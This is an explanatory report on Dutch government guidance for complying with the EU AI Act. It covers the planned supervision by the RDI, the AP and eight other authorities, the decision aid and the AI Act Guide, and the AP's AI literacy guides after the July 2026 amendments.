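# Dutch government guidance on complying with the EU AI Act, and its relation to supervision by the RDI and the AP

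## The AI Act's duties and the planned Dutch supervisors

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies in the Netherlands without needing to be written into Dutch law. To help them comply, Dutch ministries and the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), have published several tools. The main ones are an online questionnaire known as the decision aid, a written AI Act Guide, and two AP guides on AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems responsibly. None of these tools is law. Their usefulness depends on how accurately they reflect the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, and on how the future supervisors will interpret it. Those supervisors do not yet have their powers under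 the Act because the Dutch bill to appoint them, the implementation act (Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening), had not become law by December 2026.

### What the Act regulates

The AI Act's rules get stricter as the possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights grows. The Act bans a few practices, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Both examples come from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), the letter of 20 April in which the state secretary for economic affairs told parliament how the cabinet wants to organise supervision.

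High-risk AI systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to assess the product. A second part of Annex I covers fields such as aviation and rail, where the Act does not apply directly and the Commission is to work the Act's requirements into separate rules. Annex III lists about thirty uses of AI in eight fields. Many of these uses involve decisions that can change a person's life, such as admission to a school, selection for a job or eligibility for a benefit. Article 6 exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but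 it never exempts systems that profile people.

Transparency duties apply in any field. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and when content is a deepfake. The last category is general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which companies can build into many different systems. The categories can overlap, so a chatbot that screens job applicants can be both high-risk and subject to the transparency duties. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies across risk categories. The EU changed the article's wording in July 2026.

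An organisation's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer (*gebruiksverantwoordelijke* in Dutch) uses a system professionally under its own responsibility. If a municipality buys software that helps decide who qualifies for a benefit, the software company is the provider and is responsible for risk management, data governance and technical documentation. The municipality is the deployer and has fewer duties, which include following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

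A deployer can easily become a provider without noticing. Under Article 25, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. A municipality that commissions its own software and runs it under its own name is a provider from the start, even if its staff wrote none of the code.

### The dates after the AI omnibus

The duties take effect in stages, and older guidance is most likely to be wrong about the dates. The bans have applied since February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Monterie (2026), in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*, reported for the Dutch trade site Computable that the European Commission began enforcing the Act on that last date. But the Commission mainly supervises general-purpose models, and national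 authorities are largely responsible for checking chatbots and deepfakes.

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to lighten the burden on business. In an assessment of the proposal that the Tweede Kamer (the House of Representatives) published as a parliamentary paper, the Dutch cabinet identified the delay of the high-risk rules as an important change. The final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

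Some deployers, mostly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, reported in August that the AP wants the organisations concerned to start preparing now rather than use the sixteen extra months to put the work off until late 2027.

Many sources still give the old date. In its report on the cabinet's supervision plans, the Dutch trade publication Security Management said the Act would apply in full from around August 2026. That was reasonable before the omnibus, but it is now wrong for high-risk systems.

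### From the joint advice to ten authorities

The Act leaves most supervision to the member states. Each must appoint one or more market surveillance authorities, bodies that check whether AI systems on the market or in use comply. Several Dutch supervisors already dealt with algorithms under other laws. The AP can step in when an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI), an inspectorate under the economics ministry, can check algorithms that help keep telecom networks stable and secure. The cabinet had to fit supervision of the Act, which affects nearly every sector, into this existing system, and it asked the AP and the RDI how to do so.

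The AP and the RDI sent interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024 and a final version on 7 November 2024. *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (AP and RDI, 2024) starts from the principle that supervisors should sort out the Act's complexity among themselves rather than pass it on to the organisations they supervise. For Annex I products, it recommends keeping the inspectorates that already check those products, with the RDI coordinating and supplying specialist AI knowledge to any that lack it. For Annex III and the bans, it recommends a small number of authorities that would work closely with the inspectorates for education, health care and other sectors. The AP and the RDI considered making every inspectorate with a stake in an Annex III field a market surveillance authority, but concluded that this would not work. Some inspectorates could not be equipped for the job, and for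 others it conflicted with their existing role, since the Act requires product supervision along the whole chain from provider to deployer.

The advice also covered systems that companies build on general-purpose models. The Commission supervises the models, but national authorities will often supervise these systems. A Dutch firm that turns a commercial language model into a recruitment tool should therefore expect a Dutch supervisor for the tool.

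The cabinet says that it adopted most of this. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, went a little further and told Security Management that it had adopted the advice almost entirely. The April 2026 plan names ten market surveillance authorities. Besides the AP and the RDI they are:

- the transport inspectorate (ILT), the food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA), the Labour Authority (NLA) and the health care inspectorate (IGJ);
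- the financial markets authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB);
- for the courts, the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State.

The division of work below follows the tables in the letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat.

| Field | Planned supervisor |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP, except that the AFM covers manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities by financial institutions |
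| Annex III: biometrics, education, employment, benefits and essential services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration, democratic processes | AP |
| Annex III: critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT, depending on the domain |
| Annex III: credit scoring, pricing of health and life insurance | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP for the rest |
| Annex III: administration of justice | Procurator general and president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division |
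| Annex I: radio equipment | RDI |
| Annex I: other products | NVWA, NLA, ILT or IGJ, depending on the product |
| Transparency duties | AP, with AFM and DNB for financial institutions |
| General-purpose models | European Commission |

Each authority is to supervise the development, marketing and use of AI systems in its field. In the benefits software example, the AP would therefore supervise both the software company and the municipality.

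### Why the cabinet chose familiar supervisors

The cabinet chose existing supervisors mainly because companies already know them. A lift manufacturer knows the Labour Authority and a bank knows DNB, so neither has to get used to a new supervisor for AI. The choice also keeps two inspectorates from checking the same product. Where no obvious supervisor existed, the cabinet preferred to give the work to one authority, because spreading it would have meant widening several mandates and building the same expertise several times. The AP was the natural candidate, since it already works across sectors and many of the banned practices involve personal data.

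Members of parliament questioned the plan to spread supervision across ten authorities. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a collection of written questions about the plan, the liberal party VVD objected that the cabinet had explained how it was spreading supervision but not why. The Christian democratic CDA asked how a company or citizen would know which authority to turn to, and the right-wing JA21 asked which authority leads when powers overlap.

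The VVD's complaint looks weaker given why the ten supervisors are on the list. For product law and financial institutions, the existing supervisors are the default under the Act, and a member state needs grounds to depart from it. This largely explains seven of the ten, and two more are included to protect the independence of the courts. Where the cabinet was free to choose, it mostly concentrated supervision in the AP, the tenth supervisor and by far the busiest.

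The question about overlap is harder to answer. The argument that organisations would deal with a supervisor they already know holds for products and finance, but much less so for most of Annex III. A school knows the education inspectorate, but under this plan it would answer to the AP for an AI system that grades pupils. A hospital would deal with the IGJ about AI in a medical device and with the AP about a system that triages emergency patients. Responsibilities can also overlap within product law. The AP and RDI gave the example of a professional machine whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. The Labour Authority supervises the machine, while the NVWA supervises food safety. In 2024 the AP and RDI could not yet say who would be responsible. The cabinet plans to address overlap through coordination and cooperation agreements. How well that works will depend on agreements the supervisors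 still have to make.

### What the AP and the RDI would each do

Much of that coordination falls to the RDI and the AP, which wrote the advice. The RDI is to be the single point of contact for questions about supervision of the Act, both from the Commission and from anyone in the Netherlands. The two are also to promote a uniform reading of the rules, share good practice and make joint investigations possible.

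Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor (a "notified body"), and an authority must check that these assessors are competent. Within Annex III, this is relevant only to biometric systems, because the provider's own assessment is enough for the other uses. The economics minister is to be the formal authority that approves assessors for biometrics, and RDI officials are to do the work.

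The change is larger for the AP, whose best-known task so far is enforcing the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The cabinet wants AI supervision to be an independent branch within the AP, equal to privacy supervision. One board member would represent the branch publicly, and decisions about AI supervision would need that member's consent. The letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat does not specify what happens when the two branches disagree about the same system, and the CDA asked how the arrangement would work in practice.

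The authorities are also to run a joint "regulatory sandbox", where providers still developing a system can get legal and technical advice on how to meet the Act's requirements. The sandbox will not offer computing facilities or data, and it cannot suspend any rule. It could usefully complement the written guidance for organisations with hard cases, because the advice would come from the supervisors.

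### The progress of the implementation act

All of this remains a plan until the implementation act is in force. The cabinet opened a six-week public consultation on the draft on 20 April 2026, the day of its letter. According to an official note from the ministry's Directie Digitale Economie, the law did not require a consultation for a bill of this kind, but the ministry wanted one because of public interest in AI. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that the draft aims at "pure and low-burden" implementation and adds no national requirements to those in the Act. Organisations therefore do not need to wait for the Dutch bill to learn their substantive duties, which are in the Act itself.

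Alongside the consultation, the ministry needed formal reviews, including one from each intended supervisor on whether its new tasks are workable. On 7 May the justice minister asked the judiciary's governing council for its opinion, according to the council's reply (Raad voor de rechtspraak, 2026). The next steps are approval by the council of ministers, advice from the Council of State, then debate and votes in both houses of parliament. According to the official note, the bill was expected to reach the council of ministers around the summer of 2026.

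By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the bill had gone to the Council of State or the House of Representatives. This doesn't prove that it hadn't, and anyone who needs certainty can check the registers of both bodies. The draft *Voorstel van wet* doesn't settle the question. Its opening line, in which the king declares that he has heard the Council of State's advisory division, is standard in Dutch bills and is included before the Council has seen the text.

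Funding may be the bigger obstacle, because the cabinet wrote in April that it could submit the bill to the House only once it had full funding. On 17 November three members of parliament proposed a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026), noting that the government had not yet reserved money for this supervision from 2028 onwards. They asked the government to work out what the supervisors need and to report back before the spring budget memorandum of 2027. The AP, which is to get the largest share of the new work, also faces a cut. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) puts its 2027 budget at 56.8 million euros, 3.1 million less than in 2026. If the cabinet keeps to its funding condition, the bill seems unlikely to reach the House before the spring of 2027, and the supervisors could get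 their powers only some time after that.

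## The decision aid and the AI Act Guide: finding out which duties apply

Organisations first have to work out for themselves which duties they have, regardless of when the supervisors get their powers. They can use the interior ministry's decision aid or the economics ministry's AI Act Guide, a document of about twenty pages. With either one, a user starts from a particular system and ends with a list of requirements.

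### The decision aid

The decision aid (*beslishulp AI-verordening*) began as a tool for public bodies. In November 2024 the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) was developing a decision tree based on the Act in a public code repository. In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, so users can skip questions that don't apply to their system. The ministry announced the tool on 28 January 2025, five days before the Act's bans took effect, on Digital Government, the government's site about public-sector digitalisation. It was still working on the tool and asked for suggestions. According to the announcement, *Decision-making tool to help comply with European AI Act* (2025), the tool was meant to help government bodies prepare for the Act.

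Users learn whether the Act applies to their application and what requirements it must meet. They also learn its risk category, according to van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues in *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance*, a set of questions and answers on generative AI written for central government in March 2026. Since August 2025, users have also been able to save their answers as a PDF, according to Digital Government's *New tools to help implement AI Act* (2025). The file includes any comments they added to explain a choice, which is useful because several of the answers are judgements, and a colleague who reviews them a year later will want to know the reasons. The file isn't updated when the law changes, so anyone who saved a result before the AI omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 should check its dates and duties again. Users should also compare any date in a newer result with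 the current law.

In April 2026 Digital Government's *AI Act* page still presented the decision aid as a tool for government organisations. Companies can also learn a lot from it, because the Act's definition of AI, its risk categories and its roles are the same for everyone. However, public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems and assess the effects on fundamental rights, and most companies don't have to do either. A company that finds such a duty in its result should check whether it applies.

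The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Rules for working with safe AI* is a separate introduction for businesses on the English counterpart of Ondernemersplein, the government's information site for companies. It briefly summarises the categories and duties and has a section on tools for applying the Act. The European Commission has its own compliance checker, which Digital Government recommends to any organisation that works with AI.

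### The Guide's four steps

The economics ministry published version 1.0 of the AI Act Guide on 16 October 2024, according to the legal news notice DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Gids AI-verordening* (2024) takes the reader through four questions:

1. Does our system fall into one of the risk categories?
2. Is it AI as the Act defines it?
3. Are we the provider or the deployer?
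4. Which duties do we have?

For the first question, the reader compares the system with lists of banned practices, regulated products and high-risk uses. For high-risk uses, the ministry suggests looking for the field first and then the specific use, because a system can be in a high-risk field without being high-risk. For example, school timetabling software is in the field of education, but the listed uses in that field concern admission, grading, assessing a pupil's level and watching for cheating in exams. The provider must state the system's purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, and that stated purpose determines whether the system matches a listed use.

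The second question is about how the system works. Under the Act's definition, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes systems that use machine learning, as well as those that use logic-based and knowledge-based methods to learn, reason or model. A system that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act.

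Putting risk before the definition of an AI system may seem odd, since the Act covers only AI systems. Other Dutch guidance puts the definition first. The association of Dutch municipalities, VNG (2025), gave its members the same four questions but began with whether the system is AI. Europa Decentraal (2025), in an analysis for the interior ministry, put risk at step two.

Starting with risk saves many readers work. People can argue for a long time about whether a system "infers" its output, but a company can see fairly quickly that its stock-control software is on none of the lists. The order also helps readers notice simple systems that are used for serious decisions. Suppose a municipality decides who gets a benefit with a formula its own staff wrote. A reader who starts with the definition finds that the formula isn't AI and stops there, whereas a reader of the Guide already knows by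 then that the use is on the high-risk list. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs advises organisations in this position to discuss whether the system is risky anyway, and whether meeting some of the Act's requirements voluntarily would help.

The drawback is that some organisations will study the high-risk rules for a system that the Act doesn't cover. This seems minor, and a user who answers all four questions gets the same legal result in either order.

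The ministry issued version 1.1 in September 2025, and an English edition came out early that month, according to MLex's *Dutch government issues guide to EU's AI law* (2025). The new version appears to keep the order of the steps, since a summary on a pharmaceutical blog, *AI Act Guide Version 1.1* (2025), lists risk first and the definition second. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the steps as running from whether something counts as AI to the resulting obligations, which suggests the reverse. But the blog lists the steps one by one, while Pinsent Masons covers them in a single sentence, so the blog is probably right. Version 1.1 predates the omnibus. The ministry refers readers to Ondernemersplein for the latest version, so a printed or forwarded copy is worth checking against the one there before use.

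### Exceptions, and how a deployer becomes a provider

The exemption for listed uses covers systems with no material influence on a decision. Version 1.0 gives four cases, and van Ham and colleagues add useful examples to most of them in the questions and answers:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates in a large dataset;
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text;
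- checking whether human decisions depart from an earlier pattern, without replacing or influencing them;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

An organisation that relies on an exception must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. According to Van Ham and colleagues, the provider must do both before the system goes on the market. A deployer can therefore ask its supplier for those reasons.

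Version 1.0 doesn't mention that systems that profile people never qualify, which employers need to know. *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), the central government's inventory guide, does include this condition. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict how well they will do a job. Many systems that a supplier might call "preparatory" do this.

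The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs lists the two ways a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25: rebranding a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. A modification counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee it and it either makes the system fail the requirements or changes the system's purpose.

Some pages later, the Guide adds that an organisation also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot, or any other system outside the risk categories, for a high-risk task. This is probably the most likely way for most companies to become a provider, because it takes no rebranding or engineering. A manager only has to paste some CVs into a chatbot and ask who should get an interview. The ministry warns that an organisation in this position will find it very hard to meet the provider's duties and risks a fine.

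### A company that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company of 60 people buys software that ranks job applicants and puts its own brand on it. Selecting candidates is one of the listed uses in employment, and the company's size doesn't affect the classification. The company should also check whether the software reads emotions in video interviews, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

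The supplier may argue that the software only does preparatory work for a recruiter, who makes the decision. This argument normally fails because a ranking that scores each applicant on personal data is profiling, for which no exception is available, though someone with only version 1.0 might accept it. The argument is weak even without that rule, since a recruiter who interviews only the top ten has rejected everyone else on the basis of the ranking. A tool that only removes names from CVs would be different, and van Ham and colleagues give almost this case as an example of purely supporting software.

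The company next checks whether its software meets the Act's definition of AI. If the software learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer, it is AI. If it adds up points under a scheme that people wrote, such as five for a diploma and two for each year of experience, the Act doesn't apply, so the company has no high-risk duties. EU privacy law still covers the applicants' data.

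Assuming that the software is AI, the company is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it puts its own brand on the software. The table compares the main duties of the two roles, as version 1.0 of the Guide describes them.

| Subject | Duties as a deployer | Added duties as a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it and warn the provider if it seems not to comply | Run a risk management system before and during use, and a quality management system |
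| Data | Make sure, as far as possible, that input data are relevant and representative | Check the training and test data for gaps and bias |
| Human oversight | Assign people with the right knowledge and authority | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it |
| Records | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Build in automatic logging, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years |
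| Information | Tell applicants, and inform staff representatives if the system is in use in the workplace | Write instructions for use that explain the system's purpose and limits |
| Market access | None | Assess conformity, draw up the EU declaration, affix the CE marking and register the system |

The company can do the conformity assessment itself, because recruitment software doesn't need an outside assessor. As a smaller business, it may use a simplified form for the technical documentation and keep its quality management system in proportion to its size. It doesn't need to assess the effects on fundamental rights, unless it provides public services. Its high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, and the planned supervisor is the AP.

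Even so, a company that only bought the software can't meet most of the duties in the provider's column. It can't check training data it has never seen or document design choices that someone else made. Article 25 of the Act requires the original provider to cooperate when another company takes over the role, and it lets the two divide the duties differently by contract if only the name on the product has changed. The company should settle this before it applies its brand. Leaving the supplier's name on the product would be simpler still, because the company is then a deployer again, as long as it hasn't substantially changed the system. Retraining the software on the company's own hiring records could be such a change if the supplier didn't plan for it.

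### The central government's own guidance

The Guide and the decision aid are both for users who already have a system in mind. A ministry with hundreds of applications first has to find the relevant ones. The inventory guide by van Ham and colleagues, who work for or advise the government's central IT policy office, covers this earlier stage. Updated to version 1.1 in August 2025, it describes how to make an inventory, identify AI systems and then classify them.

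The inventory includes every algorithm and automated decision, because people in an organisation may use the word "AI" differently from the Act. Van Ham and colleagues advise starting with existing records, such as the public algorithm register and the privacy register, and then asking the purchasing department, the data science teams and the privacy officers what is missing. They recommend recording each system's purpose, supplier, risk category and status, and the organisation's own role. The whole process can take several months. Organisations that already have an up-to-date list can skip this stage.

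To help organisations identify AI systems, the inventory guide includes a small decision tree based on the Act's definition. It covers whether the system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, can adapt after deployment, infers its output and influences its surroundings. According to van Ham and colleagues, adaptation is optional, and inference is the main feature that separates AI from other software. They also list uses outside the Act's scope, including defence, national security and purely scientific research. Version 1.0 of the Guide has no such list.

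A flowchart then separates high-risk systems from the rest with questions about products, listed uses, exceptions and profiling. Only the accompanying text includes the condition that the product law must require an assessment by an outside body; the chart's question about products leaves it out. A toy maker who used the chart alone could therefore classify a product as high-risk when it isn't.

The March 2026 questions and answers address the fact that staff can use generative AI for almost anything, which neither the Guide nor the inventory guide covers in much depth. Van Ham and colleagues give the example of a system intended for drafting replies to job applicants. An employee can also have it judge the applicants, which is a high-risk use. They write that the organisation can then count as the provider, whereas the Guide states without qualification that it becomes one. The difference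 matters if the employee acted against instructions, and a supervisory authority or court may have to decide whether the organisation is the provider in that case. Until then, van Ham and colleagues recommend clear instructions and training.

They apply the same reasoning to VLAM-chat, a chatbot that a government IT service built for general office use. It isn't high-risk, but a ministry that lets staff use it for a high-risk task becomes the provider, so each ministry has to prevent such use. Whether AI-written code raises a high-risk question depends on where the code will run. It does if the code becomes part of a system for assessing benefit claims, but not if the code is for an ordinary website.

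### Gaps, simplifications and old dates

The tools work best for an organisation that clearly builds or uses a system. Version 1.0 of the Guide mentions importers, distributors and authorised representatives but leaves out their duties. A Dutch reseller of American recruitment software would therefore not find its role covered there, although it has duties under the Act and can itself become a provider. Version 1.0 also doesn't explain which conformity procedure a provider must follow. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs promised to cover that in a later version.

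Some answers depend on judgements that users have to make themselves. In the example, the company had to decide whether the ranking was profiling and whether retraining would be a substantial change. It can also be unclear whether a company has rebranded the software. Selling it under the company's own name clearly counts, but it's less obvious whether putting a logo only on the page where applicants upload their CVs does. The Guide doesn't address this.

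Other problems come from simplification. According to version 1.0, systems outside the risk categories have no duties under the Act, which overlooks the literacy duty in Article 4. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency writes that companies must clearly indicate when they have used AI to create or edit text or images, which is much broader than what the Act requires. For text, as the Guide correctly explains, the duty covers only publications that inform the public about matters of general interest, and it lapses if someone takes editorial responsibility. For images, audio and video, it covers only deepfakes, a limit the Guide also omits. These duties already apply, so a company that relies on the Agency's summary may be labelling far more than it needs to.

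The same page describes the high-risk exceptions as cases in which the use of AI "may be allowed". But high-risk systems are allowed without an exception if they meet the requirements, and the exceptions only remove most of those requirements.

The dates need the most care. Version 1.0 still gives the original start date for the high-risk duties. In the spring of 2026, government websites gave different dates. By 14 April, Digital Government listed the new dates, more than three months before the omnibus made them law. On 24 May, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency still listed the old ones, which were legally correct at the time, but a copy of that page saved then is now wrong. Digital Government's page also put the start of the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, a year too late, although its news item of August 2025 had the right date.

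Manufacturers need to check the Guide's list of regulated products as well as the dates. As its title shows, the European Parliament and Council's *digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026) also amended the EU regulations on civil aviation and machinery, and both fields are on that list. The list already contained an error in version 1.0, which cites the regulation on personal protective equipment as the one for gas appliances.

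## The AP's guidance on AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, imposes a duty even on organisations whose systems fall outside every risk category. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the AP published its two guides on it in January and October of that year. The omnibus softened the article's wording in July 2026, so both guides describe a stricter duty than the one now in force.

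### The old and new wording of Article 4

The original text of the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else operating or using AI systems on their behalf, such as a contractor's employees, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Organisations had to consider what these people already knew, the context in which the system would be used, and the people it would be used on.

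Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same groups. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes this new opening in *AI literacy*. The factors that organisations must consider have not changed, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface.

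Organisations no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of AI literacy, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by the German learning platform AI Campus. *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, by the skills software company MuchSkills, goes further and describes the change as a move from an obligation of result to an obligation of effort. This overstates the change, because the words "to their best extent" already made the old duty one of effort, as foreign minister van Weel called it in *Fiche* (2025), the cabinet's assessment of the proposal.

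The main difference is that the new text drops the old one's vague standard. An organisation that does nothing breaches both versions. One that runs a sensible programme with disappointing results might have had to explain itself under the old text, but probably faces much less risk now.

Some official information still resembles the old text. On 4 August 2026, Digital Government's *Transparency rules for AI systems now in force* (2026) told public bodies that their employees "must have sufficient knowledge and skills". The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes to the Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

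### Why organisations kept a duty

The Commission had wanted to go further, and in November 2025 it proposed removing the duty from organisations and instead requiring the member states and the Commission to encourage literacy. According to van Weel, the Dutch cabinet supported the aim of literacy at work but found the existing duty too unclear. It also found the Commission's alternative too unclear to take a position on.

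Two parties in the House of Representatives objected to the proposal. The social-liberal D66 asked whether companies that build and use AI shouldn't promote their own staff's AI literacy, and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA wanted companies and governments to share the responsibility. In her March 2026 reply, *Beantwoording vragen inzake Fiche*, the state secretary for the digital economy agreed that much of the responsibility lies with organisations, but wrote that a broad legal duty isn't the only way to encourage them (Aerdts, 2026). She argued that with any such duty, it must be clear to organisations what the law expects. She also pointed out that organisations would still have to do the actual work under the Commission's proposal.

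The AP had put more weight on organisations' own responsibility. It wrote in *Building AI literacy* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a month before the Commission's proposal, that organisations were adopting AI faster than they were developing their approach to literacy, and that they needed to commit more as their use grew.

The EU legislators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they wrote that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organisation, and that it burdened smaller companies in particular. They therefore kept a lighter duty on organisations and tasked the Commission and member states with helping them,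 for instance with training and examples of good practice. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate, is to recommend common objectives for that support.

The change addresses the complaint about burden better than the complaint about clarity. Companies that were unsure what counted as a "sufficient level" of literacy still don't know how much support for literacy is enough. The AP's guides are therefore still useful, even though they predate the change.

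### The AP's four steps

*Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid*, the guide the AP published in January, sets out a four-step cycle, which the AP explained further in October. An organisation identifies its systems and needs, sets goals, carries out its plans and evaluates the results, then starts again. The AP stresses that this isn't a checklist, but it does say the board should adopt and fund the plan, make someone responsible and arrange regular progress reports. It accepts that small organisations can do less than large ones. In *The EU AI Act's ten key points of AI literacy*, the law firm CMS recommended the January guide to organisations across the EU, since the Act is the same everywhere.

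**Identify.** The organisation lists all its AI systems, and the AP suggests starting from the register of data processing that the GDPR requires. For each system, the organisation notes the purpose, how autonomously the system works and what harm it could do to people's rights, health or safety. It also records who works with the system and what they already know. A staff survey can provide a baseline. The AP expects organisations to know these things "in ieder geval" (at the very least) in the Dutch edition of its October guide, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), a phrase missing from the English edition. An organisation that has already inventoried its systems to classify them can reuse that inventory.

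The AP advises organisations to set measurable goals that differ by role and give priority to the riskiest systems. In its example of a university, a lecturer who prepares teaching material with generative AI should understand how the system produces its output and that the output can be biased or wrong. Staff who use a profiling test to select students for a prestigious programme need to know more about the risks, because the result can have serious consequences for applicants. Colleagues who work with neither system only need to know that the university uses them and why.

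**Carry out.** This step includes training, with specialised courses for people who buy AI systems or make decisions about them. The AP also wants board members to learn enough to put literacy on the agenda and budget for it. Large organisations in particular can appoint an AI officer so that departments don't leave the subject to each other. The step also includes being open about which systems the organisation uses, so that employees and others can ask critical questions.

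**Evaluate.** The organisation checks whether it has met its goals, for instance through audits or by repeating the survey every year, and includes the results in its management reports. New systems or uses may require new goals.

### Records, tests and certificates

The AP advises organisations to keep internal records of their approach and progress, so they can show what they have done. They don't have to measure each person's level of AI literacy or obtain certificates. This fits with the advice to survey staff, since a survey can show which departments need help without testing anyone individually.

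The AP takes its points on records, tests and certificates from the European Commission's questions and answers on AI literacy. According to Interface, the Commission updated that page on 27 July 2026, the day the omnibus took effect. The AP's summary is therefore worth checking against the current page.

The point about certificates can save organisations money, because a course provider may present its certificate as proof of compliance. Interface advises against introducing official certification yet, since nobody has a validated way to measure literacy at work and a certificate could become a box-ticking exercise. *Break-out sessie* (2025), a report by the Dutch digital society platform ECP on a session led by an AP adviser in spring 2025, includes a similar warning that literacy could become a tick-box list without clear frameworks.

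Interface suggests that organisations unsure what to record base this on how people work with AI. Under its proposal, a record of the training is enough for general awareness. For people who need AI in their job, the organisation would also explain in writing how the training relates to their role and its risks. For those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, it would document an assessment of their competence. This last step goes beyond what the AP describes as required, but it seems sensible where a mistake could lead to someone losing a job or a benefit.

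### A municipality introduces a chatbot

Suppose a municipality puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about passports, waste collection and benefits. It enters the chatbot in its register and notes that residents see the answers without a civil servant checking them first. The chatbot doesn't decide anything, so it isn't high-risk. But a wrong answer about a deadline could make someone lose a benefit, and residents may type in medical or financial details. The people involved are the web editors, the officials who manage the contract and the contact centre that takes over when the chatbot fails. An outside company runs the contact centre, but Article 4 also covers its staff if they work with the chatbot on the municipality's behalf.

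The municipality then sets a goal for each group. Editors must be able to find out why an answer was wrong and correct it. Contact centre staff must recognise the chatbot's typical mistakes, and each of them practises on twenty real questions before the launch. Other employees only need to know that the chatbot exists and what it is for.

The municipal executive approves the budget and makes one official responsible. Training based on errors from the test period will probably help more than a general AI course. Separately from Article 4, the transparency rules require the municipality to make clear to residents that they are talking to a chatbot.

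After six months the official reviews the complaints and corrections, repeats a short survey and reports to the executive. The file can be a few pages long, containing the register entry, the goals, the training dates and the review. If the municipality later wants the chatbot to assess who qualifies for a benefit, that use would be high-risk, and the official has to return to the first step.

### What organisations told the AP

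The AP asked organisations about their approach to AI literacy in April 2025 and discussed the answers at a seminar in June. It published initial results on 27 June, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *First results call for AI literacy* (2025), and further results in the October guide. The table shows which answer each of the guide's percentages refers to, partly based on PPC Land's *Dutch authority publishes AI literacy implementation guide*, a trade news report.

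| Question | Yes | Somewhat | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI literacy on the agenda at board level? | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Does the organisation monitor AI literacy? | 22% | 45% | 33% |

The October guide doesn't give the number or kind of organisations behind these percentages, so small differences mean little. The AP also presumes that many respondents were front-runners, which is plausible because they chose to respond. If so, the figures for Dutch organisations as a whole are probably lower. Even in this group, far more boards had discussed literacy than had a system for tracking it.

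The answers also suggested that literacy often starts with one employee who takes an interest and tells colleagues. The AP calls this a valuable start but wants management to take over. Some organisations were reluctant to use AI at all, possibly because they feared that staff would use it without enough oversight.

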